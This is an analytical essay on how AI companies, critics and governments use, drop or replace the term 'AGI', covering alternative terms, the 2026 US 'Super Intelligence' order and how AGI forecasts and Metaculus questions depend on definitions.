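Some of the paper's examples have little to do with AGI. It illustrates exclusion with image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. That software was narrow AI, and developers can neglect the people their software will harm without having a grand goal like AGI.

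Even the gain from ending the illusion of consensus depends on what replaces "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that "human-level AI", "superintelligence" and "strong AI" provoke similar disagreements, so a laboratory that switched to one of these would be no better off. But a laboratory could keep "AGI" on its website and follow most of the paper's advice, provided its researchers said exactly what each project was for and how they would know if it had failed.

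## Who gains when companies use the term or drop it

Some critics accuse AI companies of using the term "AGI" to attract money, while others accuse them of dropping it to avoid attention from regulators. Both could be true, since a company can tell different people different things. But both accusations depend on investors or regulators acting differently based on whether a company uses the term, and outsiders can partly check whether they do.

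### The word as a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because its promised benefits are so vast and abstract that anything said to bring it closer takes priority over everything else. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for example, dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate, arguing that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change, so the better bet is to build data centres and let AGI solve it. AI Now objects that people who promised technical fixes in the past at least had to show how the technology would work.

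In AI Now's account, investors hear that AGI is close and pay for more chips and data centres. Only a few companies can build on this scale, so the spending strengthens those already ahead. Governments hear that the race to AGI has its own momentum, which gives them an excuse to do little about the AI that already affects people. AI Now sees a precedent in the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US government programme that spent a billion dollars in the 1980s pursuing general advances in AI and failed to meet even its own goals.

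The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender put more weight on accountability. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they describe the term as a way for executives to avoid accountability while collecting billions in private investment and public spending. They argue that "AI" inspired awe until marketing wore the term out, and that "AGI" has replaced it. People in awe of a program that predicts words may believe it can also do science by itself or fill gaps in social services. A promise of future abundance also makes present obligations seem less important. Altman, for instance, has imagined giving everyone a share of computing power once AGI exists, and Hanna and Bender see such ideas as cover for abandoning the current social contract.

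Both critiques assumed that the models were much weaker than advertised, and that assumption has held up poorly. AI Now wrote of "the shallowness of today's AI models", but an OpenAI model has since found a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. Companies can still oversell a product that works, so this progress does not refute the charge of overselling.

AI Now's account also predicts that companies will always say AGI is close but not yet here. Few people would invest if it were far off, and companies could no longer use it to justify the next round of spending if it had already arrived.

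### Dropping the word to avoid regulation

Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. He told Goldman that Altman was not showing scientific humility when he called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Tegmark thinks OpenAI wants to avoid regulation while it keeps making its models stronger, and that it is "smarter for them" to talk about AGI only in private with investors. He compared Altman's remark to a cocaine salesman saying it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

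Lawmakers and voters may demand rules if a company tells them it is about to build a machine that outperforms people at most work, but they have nothing definite to be alarmed about if it tells them that nobody knows what AGI means. If Tegmark is right, companies will say "AGI" less in public, especially to governments, and keep saying it to investors.

The cocaine comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. Lawmakers can regulate powerful AI models without defining AGI, just as they can ban cocaine by name without deciding what counts as a drug.

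Hanna and Bender, by contrast, think talk of AGI helps companies avoid regulation. They argue that promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed from the bill.

OpenAI's 2018 charter is a better example of what a company might gain from vagueness. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in the AI race, so it was reasonable to ask whether the promise now applied. As long as AGI has no agreed meaning, OpenAI doesn't have to give a clear answer.

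In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" but does not say what would trigger this. OpenAI's charter was never very firm on the point either, since it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

### Checking the charges against events

| Date | Event | AI Now's account | Tegmark's account |
|---|---|---|---|
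| January 2025 | Altman says OpenAI knows how to build AGI, and Son promises it "very, very soon" at the Stargate launch | Fits | Doesn't fit, since both spoke publicly |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 disappoints, and Altman calls the term not very useful | Fits only if the word had stopped selling | Fits |
| April 2026 | OpenAI publishes principles that rarely mention AGI | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| June 2026 | OpenAI opens its agenda for policymakers with AGI | Fits | Doesn't fit |
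| September 2026 | Brockman welcomes reporters to "the AGI era" | Fits in part | Doesn't fit |

The retreat from the term in August 2025 is the best evidence for Tegmark's view, but it has other plausible explanations. Goldman links it mainly to GPT-5's reception and to expectations the technology couldn't meet. Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at Futurum Equities, called the change "very healthy" because markets reward execution rather than stories about "someday superintelligence". If he is right, dropping the term may itself have been good salesmanship, since talking about "AGI" after a weak launch reminds investors that the product falls short of it.

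The White House also seemed unlikely to regulate AI at the time, because its AI czar, David Sacks, was calling AGI "overhyped".

Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* argues more bluntly that large language models can't reach AGI and that the companies were backing away from a promise they couldn't keep. It quotes Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, describing AGI as marketing "hypnosis". This explanation seemed more plausible in early 2026 than it does now. Models have improved a great deal since, and OpenAI's leaders started using the term again within months, which would be odd if they had privately given up.

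The September claims are awkward for AI Now as well as for Tegmark. In AI Now's account, AGI was supposed to stay on the horizon, but Brockman suggested that it was already here. AI Now could reply that superintelligence is the new horizon. Son had already named it as the next goal at the Stargate launch, and Altman proposed in December 2025 that everyone turn to defining it. That reply is fair, but it makes the account hard to refute, because the account then fits whether a company says AGI is coming, here or already past.

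### Raising money without the word

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called AGI a marketing term. Fortune (2026) reports that the company still raised $65 billion in May 2026, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. In October it filed to sell shares to the public, and on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it gives its purpose as the responsible development of "advanced AI".

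Anthropic is still selling an ambitious plan, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies the core of the business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without this. So a company can raise enormous sums with a promise at least as dramatic as AGI under another name. AI Now includes even Amodei's "geniuses in a data center" among the images that AI firms use to sell AGI. It objects to the promise, so dropping the word wouldn't resolve its complaint.

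Tegmark expected the frank conversation with investors to take place in private, but Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a public filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The length doesn't prove candour, since investors can sue a company that failed to warn them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company.

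SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, appealed to investors with the size of the AI market. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that the company valued its AI opportunities at $26.5 trillion, mostly in business applications. Its listing in June raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

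OpenAI's plans to go public don't explain much about its use of the term. Less than three months after Altman's remark on CNBC, Axios' *OpenAI is the hot buzzword on corporate earnings calls* (2025) relayed a report that the company was preparing to list at a valuation of $1 trillion. An analyst expected it to take in about $13 billion that year and lose almost $20 billion. A company in that position has reason to excite investors by talking about AGI, but also to avoid the term so that it looks dependable. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts the listing in 2027, so OpenAI has dropped the word and taken it up again while preparing to sell shares.

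### The Microsoft contract

For several years, a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the term "AGI" commercial value. If OpenAI's board had declared that the company had achieved AGI, the clause would have restricted Microsoft's access to later technology. OpenAI therefore had something to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft from denying it. Gizmodo quotes Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying that AGI as the contract defined it would not come "anytime soon", and that companies which declared it themselves were "benchmark hacking". Nadella had an interest in saying this, though he may well have believed it.

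Goldman mentions a Wired report of a debate inside OpenAI over a paper on measuring AI progress. Some people there worried that publishing the paper could make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. If the report is accurate, it is the closest thing to direct evidence that commercial interests affected what a company was willing to say about AGI.

But OpenAI never formally declared AGI while the clause was in force. Altman soon took back his claim to Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, and Brockman welcomed the AGI era only after the two companies had rewritten the agreement. Siegler concluded that OpenAI was now free to use AGI as a marketing term, with no downside. OpenAI's earlier restraint doesn't show that it was scrupulous, because a declaration would have meant a fight with its largest backer, which had reportedly considered walking away from the deal over the clause.

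### Counting the word

Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reports that OpenAI's 2018 charter mentions AGI 12 times and its April 2026 principles mention it twice. The newer document is more than twice as long, so the drop is even larger relative to length.

However, one of the two remaining mentions is in OpenAI's mission, where the term has outlasted others. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and eventually removed every reference to safety, but still describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. OpenAI (2026) began its public policy agenda in June 2026 with the same mission. If Tegmark is right, policymakers are the people OpenAI would least want to remind of AGI. The agenda is only weak evidence against him, though, because the mission is a stock sentence.

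Nobody seems to have published a count of "AGI" in earnings calls, the quarterly sessions in which listed companies answer investors' questions. Such a count would have missed OpenAI and Anthropic during the 2025 retreat, because neither was listed. The available figures are for "AI" and related terms. Axios' *AI terms skyrocket in company earnings calls* (2025) reports that mentions of "agentic AI", "digital labor" and similar phrases rose 779% in a year.

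FactSet found that 337 of 498 large US companies mentioned "AI" on their earnings calls for the first quarter of 2026, the most in ten years. Shares in those companies had risen by an average of 12.7% since the end of March, compared with 2.6% for the rest. In FactSet's comparison a quarter earlier, the companies that mentioned AI had done worse, gaining an average of 1.5% since the end of December while the others gained 5.6%.

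The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), a study of 490,000 transcripts, is more relevant to AI Now's argument. It found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI with productivity referred to future gains. Executives do sell AI largely on what it will do later, and they can do this without mentioning AGI. But honest executives would also talk this way if their companies had only begun to use AI.

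### What the timing can show about motive

The dates give some support to the innocent explanations. In November 2024, nine months before GPT-5 came out, Altman complained that a yes-or-no question about AGI was too coarse, so he didn't invent the complaint to excuse a disappointing model. Amodei had also stated his preference for "powerful AI" before GPT-5's release.

OpenAI's approach to releasing models offers another reason. In *Our principles*, Altman describes "iterative deployment", releasing AI in stages so that society can adjust to each level of capability. He says OpenAI adopted this approach after its fears about publishing GPT-2, an early language model, turned out to be misplaced. A company that expects to adjust at every stage has less use for a term that marks a single endpoint.

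Sincere companies are hard to distinguish from opportunistic ones because both would often say the same things. Both would talk AGI up after a strong model and down after a weak one, roughly as OpenAI did in September 2026 and August 2025, respectively. Statements against a company's interest are more informative. Altman's admission that GPT-5 fell short of his definition of AGI is a modest example.

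A better test would compare what one company told investors, regulators and its own staff in the same month. Little of that material is public. Goldman found that executives at Anthropic and DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled" during the 2025 retreat from the term, so insiders were still using it, though they were evidently not hiding it from reporters.

Without internal documents, the evidence can show that a company benefited from a statement, but not that it made the statement for that reason. A bad motive also would not make the statement false. Altman could have wanted to avoid regulation and still been right that people define AGI in too many ways.

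## The terms and milestones proposed instead

If "AGI" has too many definitions, a new term with a single definition would be better. AI companies have proposed several replacements, while Helen Toner suggests that people name the specific event they mean. To improve on "AGI", a replacement needs a clear meaning, a way to tell when AI has reached it, and a reason to think something important changes at that point. It also has to keep its meaning once other people start using it.

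### Powerful AI

Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" has the most detailed definition of the company terms. He set it out in *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. A powerful AI has all of these properties:

- It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
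- It has "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually", including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it uses them more skilfully than the most capable people.
- It can spend hours, days or weeks on a task by itself, as a smart employee would, "asking for clarification as necessary".
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
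- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei summarises the list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Most definitions of AGI compare one machine with one person, but his also includes the number of copies, which helps explain why he expects so much to change. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who take ten actions for every one of ours. He says AI at this level raises "civilizational concerns".

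The size of the country depends on the supply of chips as well as on the model. With a hundredth of the computers, there would be 500,000 geniuses instead of 50 million. The definition requires millions of copies, so it would no longer be met, even though each genius would be just as clever.

Some of the properties are easy to check, because a company knows how many copies of a model it can run and how fast they work. It is harder to decide what would count as evidence that a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in "most relevant fields", especially when its abilities are uneven. The OpenAI model that found the Navier–Stokes proof did the kind of mathematics Amodei describes, but the proof is no evidence that the model can write a good novel. Still, a system needs every property on the list, so one clear failure rules it out.

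The meaning shifts within Amodei's essay. He defines powerful AI as working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but later says AI systems can work "hundreds of times faster" and then gives his imaginary country an advantage of only ten to one. These are small slips in an analogy that he admits is imperfect. Other people have loosened the term further. Arena Magazine explained it as what others might call AGI "or even 'artificial superintelligence'", which brings back terms Amodei wanted to avoid. "Powerful AI" is also ordinary English for any strong model. When Fortune (2026) reported his view that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years, readers needed his definition to know what he was predicting.

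### Superintelligence with an adjective

Instead of "AGI", Meta and Microsoft both chose "superintelligence" with an adjective in front. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said the new Meta Superintelligence Labs would build "personal superintelligence for everyone". His letter *Personal Superintelligence* describes "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves and says superintelligence is "now in sight".

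Fortune (2025) called superintelligence "a vague term". Adding "personal" doesn't make it more exact, because the adjective describes who will use the system rather than what it can do. PPC Land reports that the letter also emphasises personal devices, such as glasses that understand the wearer's context. Meta could sell a very good assistant in a pair of glasses as personal superintelligence long before AI surpassed people at everything.

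Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has used "superintelligence" for something much more alarming. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Zuckerberg and Wang are probably describing different things, though Meta may hope to build a safe version of what Wang describes and give one to everybody.

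Microsoft introduced the term "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company's deal with OpenAI had limited what Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, could do. The new term therefore also presented Microsoft as a competitor.

Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) distinguishes superintelligence from AGI in the usual way, by its greater ability. In *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), he writes that humanist superintelligence must also be "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to" people. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be "a crazy suicide mission". Albergotti reports that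 Microsoft would accept less capable AI to keep it under human control.

This idea is more substantial than Meta's, because it implies that Microsoft would decline to build some systems. But "humanist superintelligence is safe" is true by definition, since a superintelligence that escaped human control would no longer count as humanist. Microsoft would need to show that it can build one. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), an essay for Project Syndicate, Suleyman requires that the system "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity", which no test on the day of release could establish.

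In the same essay he calls for "domain-specific superintelligence", a term that drops most of what distinguished superintelligence from older AI. In 1997, Deep Blue was already far better than almost everyone in one domain, chess. A superhuman system for medical diagnosis would be much more useful than a chess computer, but it would still be narrow AI.

Amazon's alternative, "useful general intelligence", keeps more of the old term. It sounds more practical than AGI, but a company would still have to specify how useful the system must be, and for what. The phrase could apply equally to software that reliably books flights and fills in expense forms and to a system that could run an airline.

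### General-purpose AI

Regulators needed a term for models that already exist, and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI" for models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Toner jokes that this is "obviously a totally different thing" from artificial general intelligence.

The terms "general-purpose AI" and "AGI" are easy to confuse, but they serve different purposes. A lawmaker who wants to regulate chatbots needs to distinguish them from spam filters, which doesn't require deciding whether a chatbot is as clever as a person. The EU AI Act's criterion of "significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission added a rough numerical guide in its 2025 guidelines. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images from text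 or video from text. A regulator can check this, though the amount of computation is only a stand-in for the range of things a model can do. The term is of little use as a replacement for AGI, because models met the definition years ago without dramatic consequences.

### Naming the event

Toner thinks people use "AGI" mainly to make two kinds of prediction. Some mean that AI still has a long way to go, and she suggests that they just say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence" if they want one word. Others mean that everything will be different after a certain point. She would like them to name the milestone they expect to cause the change and explain why. She gives four examples:

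- **Fully automated AI research** could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster.
- **AI as adaptable as humans** could cause huge job losses that the labour market never recovers from.
- **Self-sufficient AI** would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else, and "could therefore dispense with them".
- **AI with moral status**, perhaps because it is conscious, should change how people treat it.

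A system could reach one of these milestones without the others. Amodei's "country of geniuses" might automate AI research and still depend on human electricians. Someone can also agree that AI research will be fully automated but doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow, whereas a prediction about "AGI" often combines the event with its consequences.

Fully automated research is a fairly definite milestone, because it means the work would continue at the same pace if the human researchers went home, whereas people can argue about when research is mostly automated. A company could find out whether it had reached full automation, but outsiders would have to rely on what the company told them. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be one or two years from building its successor autonomously.

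Much of the change might also come before the milestone is reached. If AI did 95% of the work almost instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed, research would already be up to 20 times faster.

Adaptability avoids Altman's objection that people switch to new tasks as machines take over old ones, because a machine that learned new jobs as quickly as people do could take over the new tasks too. Workers would then have no other jobs to move to, which is presumably why Toner expects the job losses to be permanent. LeCun and his co-authors meant a similar ability by Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Adaptability is harder to measure, though. Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, but learning an unfamiliar game is very different from learning to be a plumber or a nurse.

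Self-sufficiency should be the easiest milestone to see coming, because it requires mines, power stations and chip factories that run without workers. Nobody is likely to test it by removing all the workers at once, but people would notice robots taking over one part of the supply chain after another. The milestone also includes physical work, which most definitions of AGI dropped.

Moral status is different because it may have little to do with ability. An AI system might be conscious but bad at chemistry, or brilliant at chemistry without having any experiences. Speakers who name this milestone make their worry clear, but scientists have no agreed test for it, so people could disagree indefinitely about whether AI had reached it.

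### Vivid outcomes

Even carefully worded milestones can mean different things to different people. Toner quotes AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's complaint that "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over and are easy to interpret in very different ways. Toner therefore advises people who expect radical change to describe vivid, concrete outcomes. Her examples are the death of all humans, energy output growing tenfold every year, and space probes travelling to other stars at nearly the speed of light. She credits Cotra with inspiring the last two.

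The energy example shows that a general term can hide large disagreements. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If that rate grew tenfold each year for four years, it would reach 200,000 terawatts, more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Someone who expects this and someone who expects very good office software might both say that AGI is coming soon. They would discover their disagreement at once if they talked about energy.

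Toner prefers energy to economic statistics because, as she understands it, some of the people who have thought most about such transformations think the usual measures could miss them. Also, outsiders can measure energy output but not progress inside an AI company.

Outcomes such as human extinction or a tenfold increase in energy output in a year are useful for finding out what someone believes, but they come too late to guide decisions. A government that waited for the increase in energy output would have missed most of its chances to influence what happened. To decide when to act, people need earlier signs, such as the automation of research, and an argument that connects those signs to the outcome. Risk researchers have their own terms for some of these ideas, including "transformative AI", which defines AI by its effects.

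### "Super Intelligence" by order

Toner still finds "superintelligence" useful. A reader who commented on her essay was less hopeful, because they had already seen "weird, bad and misleading definitions" of it. In September 2026 the US government adopted the word as its name for all AI.

President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that he would say "superintelligence" because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. They meant AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or can destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions.

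Trump signed an executive order on 29 September telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their websites, reports, letters and policy documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order did not change existing laws, regulations or contracts. The order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people. Spam filters fit this definition, so agencies could now call them Super Intelligence in federal documents.

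The White House justified the name by saying that frontier systems far exceed what people imagined when they first spoke of artificial intelligence. That may be true of the best models, but the order also applies the name to the weakest.

Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that organisations may find "SI" in federal documents and "AI" in laws and contracts, and can't assume that the two always cover the same systems. Federal agencies already mix the two names. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, describes it as a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

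Trump called people who kept using the old term "the enemy", but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to continue saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models that had reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". Thorne (2026), in *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, asks whether technology labels should depend on consensus or decree. He asked ChatGPT to choose between "AI" and "SI", and its answer favoured "AI", partly because "SI" can make a prediction sound like a description of something that exists.

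The order has given "superintelligence" a second meaning, but the older one survives. Technology companies usually write it as one word and the order writes it as two capitalised words, but the two forms sound the same in a speech. The Sanders and Casar bill has its own definition, so it would not ban spam filters. But a voter who hears that one politician wants to ban superintelligence and another wants schoolchildren to explore it could reasonably assume they mean the same thing.

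The meaning may change again, because the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. A definition that required a minimum level of ability would make the term more informative, but agencies would then need another name for the systems below that level.

### Old faults in new terms

| Term | Could anyone tell when AI reaches it? | Does it mark a threshold? | Is its meaning drifting? |
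|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Partly, from Amodei's list | Yes, because of the number and speed of copies | Somewhat |
| Personal superintelligence | No | No | Yes, between a product and a danger |
| Humanist superintelligence | Not the requirement of permanent control | Unclear | Yes, towards narrow systems |
| Useful general intelligence | No | No | Too loose to say |
| General-purpose AI | Yes, roughly | Only for deciding which rules apply | People confuse it with AGI |
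| Fully automated AI research | Yes, inside the company | Probably, though effects may start earlier | Yes, if people drop "fully" |
| AI as adaptable as humans | Partly | Yes, for jobs | Depends on the tasks people choose |
| Self-sufficient AI | Yes | Yes, for dependence on people | Little sign so far |
| AI with moral status | No agreed test | Yes, for how people should treat it | People already disagree about it |
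| "Super Intelligence" in the US order | Existing AI already qualifies | No | Yes, from the day of the order |

The company terms mostly repeat the faults of "AGI", and a term that only one company uses is also harder to challenge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about what AGI is, but they use the same word, so a critic can ask which of them is right. "Personal superintelligence" is Meta's own term. If Zuckerberg announced that Meta had achieved it, there would be no rival company's definition to check the claim against. The companies also chose flattering words for their own products, such as "personal", "humanist" and "useful". Amodei's term is better because he wrote down what it requires, but he could have attached the same list to "AGI".

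Toner's milestones are clearer, but they are long, and people like short names. She doesn't expect "AGI" to disappear quickly, and she thinks vagueness helps in a word like "AGI-pilled", which describes someone who thinks AI will soon be very good and a very big deal. Her milestones could also become vaguer as people shorten them. For example, Altman's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 sounds like fully automated AI research, but OpenAI could have such a system and still employ hundreds of human researchers. If the company says in advance which jobs people will have stopped doing by then, outsiders can check its announcement against that list.

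## What dropping the term does to forecasts

Forecasters call a test like that, written down before the event, a resolution criterion. It determines whether a forecast came true, so it should name the event, the deadline and whoever settles doubtful cases. If the forecast is "It will rain in Leeds tomorrow", people could disagree about whether a two-minute drizzle in one suburb counts. "The weather station at the airport will record at least one millimetre of rain tomorrow" leaves much less to argue about because it specifies where the rain is measured and how much is needed.

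Nobody can score a forecast without a test for whether the event happened. Under the Brier score, a common scoring method, a forecaster who gave an event probability p gets a penalty of (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't. If people can't agree whether it happened, x has no value and they can't calculate the penalty.

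### "AGI 2027"

State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes nine predictions for the following 12 months. The last one reads, in full, "AGI 2027," but the report doesn't define AGI. It is otherwise unusually careful about grading its predictions, and it rated the previous year's ten as two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on nine predictions, considers the one about AGI the only one that nobody can grade, because at the end of 2027 one person will say that AGI has arrived, another will say that it is still far off, and neither will be able to prove the other wrong. The other eight are about events, such as a US state requiring businesses to accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents.

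Lee finds one of the previous year's failed predictions more useful. The report had predicted that AI agents would account for more than 5% of a large retailer's online sales. Agents started buying things, but they accounted for far less than 5% of sales, so readers learned that AI shopping existed and was still small.

Lee also offers a defence of predicting when AGI will arrive without defining it. People have not agreed on a definition, and choosing one largely determines the predicted date, so it may be more honest not to choose. But a forecaster who doesn't want to choose can give separate dates for two or three definitions.

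In spring 2026 Kantrowitz asked Greg Brockman of OpenAI whether he agreed with Jensen Huang that AGI had been achieved, and Brockman said he was "basically like 70-80% there". He didn't say what the percentage measured. It could be the share of computer tasks that AI can do, the share of his own requirements for AGI that it meets, or how confident he was that AGI had been achieved. By contrast, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors gave GPT-5 a score of 57%, and readers could look up which abilities had lost it marks.

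Brockman suggested that the missing part might be a higher "floor". He expected AGI to remain jagged but still be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. OpenAI could turn this into a measure by listing such tasks and counting the successes. Even then, a score of 75% would not imply a date for AGI, because the last quarter could take longer than the first three. By September Brockman was welcoming reporters to the AGI era, but nobody could check whether the missing 20 or 30% had been achieved.

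### Every task or every job

The date people give also depends heavily on how the question describes the event. In 2023, Katja Grace and her co-authors surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 2116.

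80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, calls the 69-year gap puzzling because occupations are bundles of tasks, so a machine that can do every task in a surgeon's job can do the job. The review suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, or may not have thought carefully about the questions.

The first explanation doesn't fit the wording well. Grace and her co-authors told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for full automation, the 774 people who answered that question gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who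 has just thought about a job that is so hard to automate may well choose a later date.

Like the 2023 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first in the series, found a much later date for full automation of labour, which its 352 respondents put 122 years away on average.

A stricter threshold can also make the forecast date much later without any inconsistency. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences what share of paid human work machines could do. The median respondent thought that 21.5% was already feasible, and gave even odds of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. Two people who accept this forecast would therefore give dates for "AGI" 25 years apart if one means 90% by the term and the other means 99%.

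These surveys are now old, so the dates researchers gave in them are not much of a guide to what researchers expect today. The surveys are still good evidence that the framing of a question affects the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists these framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

A new term doesn't remove the problem by itself. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invented "high-level machine intelligence" for a 2012–2013 survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They wanted to avoid the notion of a general human level, so they defined the new term as a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified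 what they meant by "most", and whether they had in mind most professions or the professions that most people work in. A machine that could do the 20 most common jobs might meet the second definition but not the first.

### Two AGI questions on Metaculus

Since 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus has asked when AI systems will meet written criteria. Anthony (2020) posed the easier question in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and a harder one about the first "general AI system" followed that August. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces most of the harder question's criteria, and a discussion called *In what year will we have AGI* summarises all four, including the programming test. For both questions, one unified system must meet every criterion.

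| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, an old chatbot competition | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on the Winograd test of working out what pronouns refer to | An average of 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
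| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% of the problems in APPS, a programming test, on the first try |
| Game or physical task | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from human instructions |
| Median date, second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
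| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The dates come from Metaculus, where about 1,800 people had made forecasts on the first question and 1,900 on the second. Both questions were still open. The last row leaves out a 25% chance of an earlier date and a 25% chance of a later one. Someone quoting Metaculus on when to expect AGI may correctly say either 2027 or 2030, depending on the question.

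80,000 Hours thinks the harder definition is both too strict and not strict enough. An AI that could do most remote jobs would still fail if it couldn't assemble the car, and robotics is lagging behind other abilities. But an AI could pass all four parts without being able to manage a long project or produce a new scientific insight. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't count toward either question.

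The easier question began as a forecast of AGI, but it may now depend largely on when somebody gets a general model to play a video game from 1984. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February post by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI. By his count, AI had met three of the four conditions, leaving only the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation, GPT-3 with the pronouns and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single system to meet every condition, although a newer model could presumably meet those three.

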